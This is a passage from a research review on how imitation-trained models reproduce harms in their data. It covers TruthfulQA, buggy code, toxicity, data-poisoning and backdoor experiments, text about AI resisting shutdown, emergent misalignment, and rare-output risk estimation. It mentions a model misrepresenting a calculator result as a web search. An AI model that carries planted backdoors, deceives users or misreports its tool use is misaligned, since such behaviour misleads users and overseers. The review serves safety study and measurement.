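The small models scored as more truthful partly because their answers contained little information. For example, the smallest GPT-3's answer to a question about what happens if you smash a mirror was that a mirror reflects light and that you can't see anything if you smash it. Lin and colleagues count such answers as true but uninformative. A multiple-choice version of the test removes this advantage, but the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo/J was still 12% less truthful on it than the 125-million-parameter one.

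That version has its own weakness, since it may put true answers at a disadvantage. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) points out that the benchmark's true answers tend to be long and cautious and its false ones short and confident. The multiple-choice score depends on the probability of each whole answer, which tends to fall as an answer gets longer.

The choice of questions also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues tried their first questions on it and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, then wrote 380 more without testing them. This selection can't directly explain the trend in other model families. Larger models also did better on questions with the same form that didn't involve misconceptions, so the questions' form was probably not the main problem.

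Each misconception is rare in the training text as a whole, but the false answer may be the most common one when the subject comes up. The models always chose the most likely next word. As with the chess models, this exaggerates mistakes that are common in their context and removes those that are rare there. The benchmark therefore supports the hypothesis for falsehoods that are rare overall but common in context, but it hardly tests falsehoods that only a minority of texts on the subject repeat.

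### Buggy code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Codex wrote more bugs when its prompt contained subtly buggy code, even when the prompt also asked for correct code. It wrote better code after a clean prompt, so it could have avoided many of these bugs. Similarly, the chess model Maia-2 still detected threats that it ignored when playing as a weak player.

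The prompts contained kinds of bugs that are common in public code, such as counting one step too many. Programmers who have just made one mistake are probably more likely to make another, so here, too, the harmful pattern is common in its context. A faithful imitator should therefore write more bugs after buggy code.

The gap between clean and buggy prompts grew with model size, but larger models also wrote more correct code overall, as McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) note in *Inverse Scaling*, so the wider gap is weaker evidence than it seems. If a small model solves 10% of problems after a clean prompt and 8% after a buggy one, while a large model solves 50% and 40%, the gap grows from 2 to 10 percentage points, but buggy prompts reduce both models' success rates by the same proportion, one fifth.

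Later models also repeat programmers' mistakes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) asked seven models to complete code in places prone to bugs. They produced about as many buggy completions as correct ones, and 44% of the bugs were identical to ones in the code's history. Some of these matches may be copies from the training data, but a model could also make an easy mistake without copying it.

### Trends that reversed at larger scale

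The falsehoods and the bugs prompted a wider search for inverse scaling, which means that a model's performance on a task gets worse as its general ability to predict text improves. McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest for such tasks, the Inverse Scaling Prize, and gave awards to 11 of 99 submissions. They proposed four causes:

- In four winning tasks, the model relied on memorised text instead of its instructions. For example, it completed a famous quotation when told to end it differently.
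- In another four, it did an easier task that resembled the real one.
- In two, the worked examples in the prompt were correct but misleading.
- In one, it imitated an undesirable pattern in its training data.

In the only task in the last group, the model is given "if P then Q" and told that Q is false, and must conclude that P is false. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models copy human errors in such reasoning. But the people who checked the task agreed with the correct answers 98.8% of the time, so the error can't be universal, and the contest didn't measure how often it appears in training text. Most of the winning tasks therefore provide little evidence about whether larger models reproduce more of the harmful text they were trained on.

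*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the same 11 tasks and found that performance on six of them fell with model size and then recovered. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on every task either followed this pattern or stayed flat. McKenzie and colleagues also found a task on which performance improved with size and then got worse, so extrapolating from small models can either underestimate or overestimate how well larger ones perform.

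These reversals are consistent with the argument about imitation. A more capable model may avoid a failure that comes from confusing two tasks. But if a false answer is the most likely continuation in the training text, better prediction alone is no reason to expect a raw model to stop giving it. A worked example can still help, because it changes the context to one in which careful answers are more likely.

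Some inverse trends persist in current models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that in forecasting, more capable models, including the most advanced, do better when the score depends on yes-or-no questions. They do worse when it covers the whole range of outcomes they predict, because they commit too strongly to one outcome. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 benchmark problems that small models solved 66% of the time and large ones, with up to 405 billion parameters, only 42%. The paper chose these problems because they showed this pattern, and they made up at most 11% of any benchmark.

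Neither result concerns harmful text. *TruthfulQA*'s main comparison is also of limited use for judging current assistants, because it used models from 2021 or earlier, most of which had no post-training for truthfulness.

### Toxic text

Raw models sometimes write toxic text even without a toxic prompt, but a toxic prompt makes it much more likely. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) gave non-toxic prompts to GPT-2, a raw model from 2019, and 4.2% of its outputs exceeded the threshold for toxicity. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), two 7-billion-parameter models had a 96% and 98% probability of producing toxic text when given toxic prompts, but their replies to non-toxic prompts were mostly harmless. Toxic text is therefore another behaviour that can be rare overall but common in some contexts.

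There is little evidence on the effect of model size. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites four studies and concludes that smaller models often have lower toxicity rates. This fits the hypothesis. But researchers would have to measure the toxicity rate in the training data for similar contexts to tell whether larger models come closer to that rate or overshoot it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, varied the data instead of the size. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text and added posts from 4chan, an unmoderated and often abusive forum, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then compared several ways of making the models less toxic:

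- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers.
- Preference training (a method called DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one.
- Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes.

The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on two sets of prompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
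|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

In the first row, the raw model reproduced the harm in its training data, becoming more toxic when the data did. The other rows show the reverse, because the model trained with 4chan data was easier to correct. Li and colleagues found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from that model's internal activity. They argue that a clearer internal representation of toxicity makes a model easier to steer away from it without changing much else.

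Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan. Text that makes up a tenth of the training data is also far from rare. Many of the prompts were provocative, so the scores don't measure how often the models would produce abuse in an ordinary conversation.

### Text about misbehaving AI

Training text can also describe a harmful behaviour without demonstrating it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown makes it more likely to choose such actions. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

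The models then answered questions that each described a situation, stated that the model was an AI assistant, and offered one acceptable and one harmful action. The researchers had generated thousands of training documents about situations similar to those in the questions based on articles, but none for the questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action before post-training.

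| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Left as found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| About 1% added on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text lowered the share of harmful choices, so ordinary writing about AI does seem to influence a raw model. But simple copying can't explain the other results in the table. Each article question had on average about 2,800 added documents in which an AI took the harmful action. That made the behaviour so common in that context that a faithful copier should have chosen it most of the time. Yet the share of harmful choices rose by only six percentage points, to about what random guessing would give, and did not rise at all on the textbook questions. The documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect.

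After identical post-training, the model trained with extra text about misbehaving AI made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on unaltered web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to correct, as in the 4chan experiment. The model trained with text about well-behaved AI kept its advantage after post-training. When prompted for helpful, harmless and honest answers, it chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unaltered text.

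Text about misbehaving AI also changed the raw model more when it came near the end of training, which fits the earlier finding that models retain late passages better. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, at a single size, and tested it by having it choose between two written options. The experiment can't show whether such text affects larger models more, or how often any of these models would misbehave during real work.

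### Small amounts of harmful fine-tuning data

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest comparison by model size in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 post-trained models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, for five passes through each set of 5,000 examples. Between 0% and 2% of the examples in each set were harmful, and the smallest non-zero share was 0.5%, or 25 examples.

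They scored each model's harmful behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose during fine-tuning. The table shows how much more their regression predicts the score will rise for a model with ten times as many parameters, assuming the regression used natural logarithms. The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if model size made no difference.

| Harmful behaviour in the data | Additional rise in score | p-value |
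|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Hostile answers about one politician | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code when the prompt mentions a particular year | 0.06 | 0.129 |

Larger models learned the first two behaviours more readily, but the evidence for the third is only suggestive. All three behaviours were rare in the fine-tuning data but were the normal response in the situations where they appeared. For example, the harmless examples in the first set were passages from books, so every harmful request in the set received a helpful answer. The results therefore suggest that larger models learn more quickly what to do in an unusual situation. They don't show what happens when a model is trained on 98 refusals and two helpful answers to the same kind of request.

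The score also combines a model's tendency to comply with its ability to write a good answer. Answers to harmful requests score higher if they are specific and convincing, and larger models generally write better answers. Some of the trend could therefore come from larger models giving better answers when they comply, even if they comply no more often. Bowen and colleagues offer two other explanations. Larger models may learn more from each example, or fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily.

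In Google's Gemma-2 family, by contrast, larger models learned less of the first two behaviours. The smallest Gemma-2 model was more susceptible than other models of its size, so the trend may reflect an unusually susceptible small model rather than unusually robust large ones. Bowen and colleagues also mention distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, as a possible cause. They found no sign that the effect of size changed between shares of 0.5% and 2%, but this check was exploratory and covered a narrow range.

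Fine-tuning can also produce harmful behaviour that its data does not contain. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and asked them to complete unrelated sentences. One model completed a sentence about being betrayed with a plan to threaten the person with a gun. When fine-tuned on secure code instead, the same model wrote that it would end the friendship.

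Of 12 open models fine-tuned on insecure code, only two misbehaved broadly in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Across these 12 models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and misbehaviour was 0.67. The violence didn't come from the fine-tuning data, so a more faithful imitator of that data would have written insecure code and otherwise behaved normally. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the problem by stopping training early, when the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task.

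### Planted documents in pretraining

Fine-tuning data is small and concentrated, whereas a rare pattern in pretraining data is diluted by billions of tokens of other text. Researchers can control exactly how much of the pattern the data contains by planting documents in it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents, which were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about one in every 600,000 training tokens.

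This is strong evidence that a model can learn an extremely rare pattern, but it doesn't show that size helps, because the smallest model learned the pattern from the same number of documents and at about the same stage of training as the larger ones. When Souly and colleagues halved or doubled the ordinary text for their two smaller model sizes, the planted behaviour was about as strong. This differs from Wei and colleagues' earlier finding that more ordinary text weakens a model's memory of inserted passages. One possible reason is that switching to gibberish after a fixed phrase takes much less capacity than storing a passage word for word.

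Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied one-sided claims that a company is better than its rival, which are closer to ordinary misinformation. They measured how often a model gave more probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in this rate over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, for three shares of planted text.

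| Parameters | Raw, 0.001% | Raw, 0.01% | Raw, 0.1% | Post-trained, 0.001% | Post-trained, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260M | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709M | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

For the raw models, size made a large difference for the rarest claims and almost none for the most common ones. This looks like the pattern Huang and colleagues found with their invented tasks, where small models fell behind only on the rarer tasks.

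But the larger models were also trained on more planted text. Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens of training text per parameter, so at the same share of planted text, the largest model got 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest. When the number of planted tokens was similar, a model with eleven times as many parameters showed only a slightly larger shift in preference. The 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points after training on about 260,000 planted tokens, at a share of 0.01%. The 709-million-parameter model shifted by 11.1 points after training on about 284,000, at a share of 0.001%. As in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the amount of planted text seems to have mattered more than its share or the size of the model.

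Developers usually train larger models on more text. If harmful material makes up a constant share of the web, a larger model will be trained on more of it and may learn it better for that reason alone. The stage of training can also affect comparisons between model sizes. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that the damage from randomly corrupted training text depended on both model size and the stage of training.

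### What remains after post-training

Post-training removed most of the planted preferences in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, and it removed more of them from larger models. When the share of planted text was largest, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift in preferences, and the two largest kept less than 15%. A larger model that learns more from its pretraining text may therefore show less of what it learned when it acts as an assistant.

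In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that larger models performed a planted harmful action more often. After post-training, the action appeared on 13% of the relevant prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% with 1.7 billion and 93% with 4 billion. Bowen and colleagues cite earlier work by Hubinger and co-authors in which safety training removed hidden behaviour less effectively from larger models.

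The type of behaviour may explain the difference. Post-training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which could easily weaken a general preference for one company. It would seldom include the unusual situation that triggers a hidden behaviour, so it would do little to change the model's response there. A larger model may also distinguish more sharply between the two kinds of situation.

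The measurements also differ. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt if the harmful action appeared at least once in 32 tries. If every prompt were equally likely to produce the action, a model that took it in 8% of tries would score 93%, and one that took it in 0.44% of tries would score about 13%.

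## How do sampling and repeated use change the amount of harm?

The same trained model can do very different amounts of harm depending on the sampling method and how often people use it. Cautious sampling nearly eliminates mistakes that are rare in their context, but it makes those that are usual in their context even more common. Heavy use makes rare harm likely to happen somewhere, since people who run a model millions of times should expect some one-in-a-million outputs.

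### Temperature

The sampler of a language model or chess model can adjust the model's probabilities before it picks an option. With a temperature *T*, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more likely options, and at a temperature of 0 the sampler always picks the most likely one.

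At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares each probability. If a model gives a harmful option a 2% probability and a safe one 98%, the harmful option's probability falls to 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.98²), or 0.04%. The table also shows a harmful option that starts at 60%, again with one alternative.

| Temperature | Harmful option that starts at 2% | Harmful option that starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 55% |
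| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 0.00002% | 84% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

In the first version of the cart example, where every scene looks the same, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would cut walkway entries from 2% of runs to 0.08%. In the version with the lorry, 80% of demonstrators enter the walkway when the lorry blocks the left side. At the same temperature, the imitator would enter it in 94% of those cases, raising walkway entries from 2% of all runs to about 2.4%.

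The effect of temperature also depends on how many forms each behaviour takes. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model gives one fixed harmful reply a probability of 10% and divides the other 90% equally among 30 wordings of a safe reply, at 3% each. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of the harmful reply to 27%, and at 0 the model always gives it. Language models apply the temperature to one token at a time, so the exact figures would depend on where the wordings diverge. But a low temperature can favour a minority behaviour if the majority behaviour is worded in more varied ways.

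Diffusion and flow models don't usually output a probability for each option, so they have no temperature in this exact sense, but guidance has a similar effect in image generators.

### Chess models that outplay their demonstrators

At a low temperature, an imitator can perform better than everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that this can't happen at a temperature of 1, provided the demonstrators all face the same situations equally often. A perfect imitator then scores the average of its demonstrators, so it can't beat the best of them. Its rate of harm is also the average of theirs. If nine drivers never enter the walkway and a tenth does so in 20% of runs, a perfect imitator of the group enters it in 2% of runs, which makes it more dangerous than nine of its ten demonstrators.

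They then trained three chess models, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games. The first learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models received the moves as text, without the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. Each model played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. They outplayed those players only at low temperatures. The third model never rose above its limit of 1500.

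To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took positions from the first model's games and used Stockfish to grade the moves the model would choose at different temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, and the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. Most of the gains came from a small share of positions. This fits their explanation that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

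Part of the rise in rating may simply come from fewer losses due to illegal moves. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, and illegal moves are probably more common at high temperatures.

### When the majority is wrong

Zhang and colleagues compare low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the demonstrators. If 30% of players find the best move and the other 70% are split among ten different mistakes, the best move still wins the vote. This works only if the players' errors are largely uncorrelated. If 40% of them make the same mistake, the model will make it every time, as in the earlier chess traps.

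This may be why the third model did not improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like one rated 1500 with random errors added, while a player rated 1500 is not simply a noisy version of one rated 2000. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players in the 1500 dataset chose less varied moves than players in the other two datasets. But this measurement covers mostly openings and endgames, so it supports the explanation only modestly.

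Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the voting account with facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each knew a set share of the facts and held independently drawn wrong beliefs about the rest, then trained GPT-2 on the experts' text. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always took the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

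They also describe two ways a model can outperform its demonstrators without outvoting their errors. The first is selection. Lawyers write more about law than other people do, so a model trained on everyone's text learns mostly from lawyers when the subject is law. In a second experiment, each expert wrote more often about the subjects it knew best. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Abreu and colleagues propose selection as the remedy for shared misconceptions, but the experts' wrong beliefs still seem to have been random, so the experiment is not a strong test of that proposal.

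Selection effects in the training data can also make a model less safe. If careful drivers stay at home when the roads are icy, most recordings of driving on ice will come from less careful people, and the model will learn its behaviour on ice from them. Lowering the sampling temperature wouldn't fix this, because careless driving is the most common behaviour in that situation.

The second way is to combine knowledge. Abreu and colleagues asked a larger model questions that required two facts from different experts, so no single expert could have answered them. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A model that can do this could also work out something dangerous that none of its demonstrators knew, even if it imitated them well.

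### Small risks over many decisions

If each decision carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one harmful event in *n* decisions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each decision independently carries a 0.1% risk of a harmful act, the chance of at least one such act is 63% after 1,000 decisions and more than 99% after 5,000. An act with a one-in-a-million probability per run should occur about ten times in ten million runs, and the chance that it never occurs is about 1 in 22,000.

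A human who made the same decisions with the same risk would cause as much harm as a faithful imitator. The imitator adds to the total harm only if people use it more than they would have used its demonstrators, which is likely when it is cheap and available to everyone.

The chance of any harm depends heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose a policy always fails in one scene out of 1,000 and never fails in the others, as a policy that had memorised its recordings might. If it makes 1,000 decisions in a single randomly chosen scene, the chance of any harm is only 0.1%, but any harm that occurs will occur 1,000 times. The average number of harmful events is one, the same as if each decision had an independent 0.1% chance of failure.

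Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of repeated sampling on five chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. They gave each model 313 such requests, with no tricks to get round its training. For each request, they took one answer at a temperature of 0 and 10,000 at a temperature of 1, and used another model to judge which were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

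| Model | One answer at temperature 0 | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column doesn't mean that these models usually comply, because a request with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer would have a 63% chance of counting against the model. But the column is relevant when a user can press "regenerate" without limit, and a test with one answer per request would miss nearly all of this risk.

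Small changes in wording can also matter more than the number of attempts. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about five times in a trillion attempts. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of the request, the one most likely to produce a harmful answer had an estimated rate of 1.5 in a thousand.

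### Estimating what is too rare to observe

Estimates as small as five in a trillion can't come from counting. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which works as follows:

1. Alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often.
2. Sample answers from the altered model and judge which ones are harmful.
3. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.
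4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of samples.

If the altered model is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of an event. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting for similar accuracy, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's accuracy limits the accuracy of its estimates.

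Always taking the most likely token doesn't make rare harm impossible either, because an unusual input can make a harmful token the most likely one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies this case in small language models, for tokens that are the most likely output on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion random inputs. Its method breaks the rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the step before it has happened.

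The paper's method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety team might want.

### Forecasting from a small test

Developers also need to know about requests they haven't tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a few hundred or a thousand test requests to forecast the worst of many thousands of future ones. They measure the probability that each test request produces a harmful output, even if that output never appears. They base the forecast on how quickly the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases.

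They found that the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this continues, it will be about 2.7 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000, which is a probability of about 1.7%. In practice, they fit a straight line to the ten highest test results on a suitable scale and extend it.

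Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the worst request among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. They also found that the chance of at least one harmful output could be high even when no single request was very risky, because many small probabilities added up.

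In most of these tests, "harmful output" meant one specific sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the risk in the rest, with good results.

Such forecasts assume that the test contains the same kinds of request as real use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why this assumption can fail even when the test requests and real requests come from the same source. If one request in 100,000 is of an unusual kind that almost always triggers harm, a test of 1,000 requests will probably contain none of that kind, and the fitted line will describe only ordinary requests. The problem is most serious for harm that is rare overall but common in one context.

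They checked the forecast on real user messages marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the error showed no trend with model size. They also fine-tuned models to make the forecast more accurate. On the toxic messages, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2 in a small model and barely changed the model's other behaviour.

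A developer with past conversations can test on those instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI removes the last reply from real ChatGPT conversations, has a new model write a replacement, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. OpenAI uses that rate as a prediction, which it can compare with the rate after release. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

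The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. It predicted that the model would use a browser tool as a calculator and present the result as a web search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but this happened 35.2 times per 100,000. The simulation was more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model for only 11 of 20 behaviours, though it did better on those whose rates changed substantially.

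This method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. To estimate such risks, developers still need importance sampling or extrapolation, along with deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

### Asking the demonstrator when in doubt

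The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues limits the risk while it acts. Suppose it considers two models of the cart's driver equally plausible:

| | Pass at −1 m | Pass at +1 m | Enter the walkway | Ask the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 0% | |
| Model B | 49% | 49% | 2% | |
| Imitator | 49% | 49% | 0% | 2% |

The imitator gives each action the lower of the two probabilities and lets the demonstrator act in the remaining 2% of cases. As long as its candidate models include the true one, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action itself than the demonstrator would be. If it lets the demonstrator act with probability *q*, an action's total probability is therefore at most (1 + *q*) times its probability under the demonstrator alone, and an action the demonstrator would never take remains impossible. As the imitator learns, *q* shrinks and its behaviour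 gets closer to the demonstrator's.

Learning can be slow when the models differ only in a rare behaviour. If model A is right, each answer from the demonstrator makes model B only 2% less plausible relative to A. Suppose the imitator drops a model once its share of plausibility falls below one in 1,000. It would need about 340 answers to drop model B. If it asks one question in every 50 decisions, that would take about 17,000 decisions.

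Unlike most theory of imitation learning, the guarantee doesn't require a world that restarts after every failure. It has several other costs:

- The true demonstrator must be among the candidate models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic.
- Someone must choose the threshold for dropping a model. A low threshold means more questions, and a high one risks dropping the true model. The right choice depends on how plausible the true model was at the start, which nobody knows.
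- The demonstrator must remain available indefinitely, although the questions become less frequent.
- The consequences of an action must not depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

The formal bound on harmful events is also extremely loose. It approaches zero very slowly as the demonstrator becomes less likely to cause the event. The travel-agent example starts with about half a million equally plausible models, and there the bound is below 100% only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event has more than 10¹⁶ zeros after the decimal point. The theorem therefore supports the design in principle, while the practical evidence comes from the simulation, in which no client left.

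None of this prevents the imitator from copying harm that the demonstrators do. If model B is right, the imitator at first enters the walkway in only 0.04% of runs, when it asks the demonstrator and the demonstrator chooses the walkway. Model A gives that action a probability of zero, so a single entry rules out model A. From then on, the imitator enters the walkway in 2% of runs without asking.

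Repeated use weakens the guarantee further, because the bound applies to a whole period rather than to each decision. If the demonstrator has a 0.1% chance of an accident per decision, it will more likely than not have at least one accident in 1,000 decisions, so a guarantee about unlikely events offers no protection against that.

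## Can the harmful behaviours be removed while the useful ones are kept?

Engineers can often remove much of the harmful behaviour and keep most of the useful behaviour if they can tell the two apart. They can discard harmful examples before training, change how the model learns from them, or block harmful actions when the model runs.

| Remedy | When it acts | What someone must supply | How it can fail |
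|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding demonstrations or text | Before training | A score or label for each item | It misses some harm and loses useful examples |
| Using flawed data only at some noise levels | During training | A division into good and flawed data | The chosen noise levels don't suit the flaw |
| Pushing the policy away from failures | During training | A record of which runs failed | It imitates actions that are successful but dangerous |
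| Labelling the quality of the data | During training and use | A quality label for each item | The behaviour remains available under the other label |
| Safety filter | At run time | A safety rule and sensors to check it | It covers only the hazards in the rule |

### Scoring and discarding demonstrations

Engineers curate robot demonstrations by giving each one a quality score, discarding the lowest-scoring ones and training on the rest. The score might measure how smooth a movement is or how closely it resembles others. Researchers often test such a metric on demonstrations with known defects by calculating its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen clean demonstration above a randomly chosen defective one. A perfect metric scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

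A high AUROC does not guarantee a good policy. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) compared seven metrics on a simulated task in which a robot arm carries a bowl to a plate. In 64 of the 80 demonstrations, the gripper opened too early and dropped the bowl. For each metric, Bedi trained a small regression policy on the 60 demonstrations that the metric ranked highest.

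| Demonstrations used | AUROC of the metric | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 16 clean ones | – | 93.3% |
| Smoothness and gripper timing combined | 0.76 | 91.1% |
| Similarity to clean demonstrations | 0.64 | 90.0% |
| Low variation in actions | 0.28 | 77.8% |
| Smoothness | 0.45 | 63.3% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 58.9% |
| Gripper timing | 0.80 | 13.3% |
| Outlier detector | 0.44 | 3.3% |
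| All 80 | – | 3.3% |

Gripper timing, which measures how late the gripper first opens, was the best at detecting defects. Bedi describes the policy trained on the data it filtered as the worst, but the outlier detector's policy did worse. Among the defective demonstrations, gripper timing favoured those in which the bowl fell slightly later, and it discarded some clean ones. Similarity to clean demonstrations was a weaker detector, but Bedi argues that it reliably removed the most damaging recordings. It also requires demonstrations already known to be clean.

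With only 16 clean demonstrations, even a perfect ranking would have left 44 defective ones among the 60. The results therefore depended heavily on which defective demonstrations remained. They also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for the nearest-neighbour metric.

Other experiments also found that a metric's detection score is a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performs. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), an earlier paper by Bedi, two metrics with nearly identical AUROCs produced policies eleven percentage points apart. Curating with scores based only on the robot's actions could produce a worse policy than not curating. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026) used a more expressive policy that could represent five modes. One metric had an AUROC of 0.71 and another 0.45, but the resulting policies were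 about equally successful.

Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, compared three strategies on three tasks. Scoring each phase separately was never the best, even though the early release affected only the lifting phase. Averaging the phase scores diluted the useful signal from the lift with noise from the other phases.

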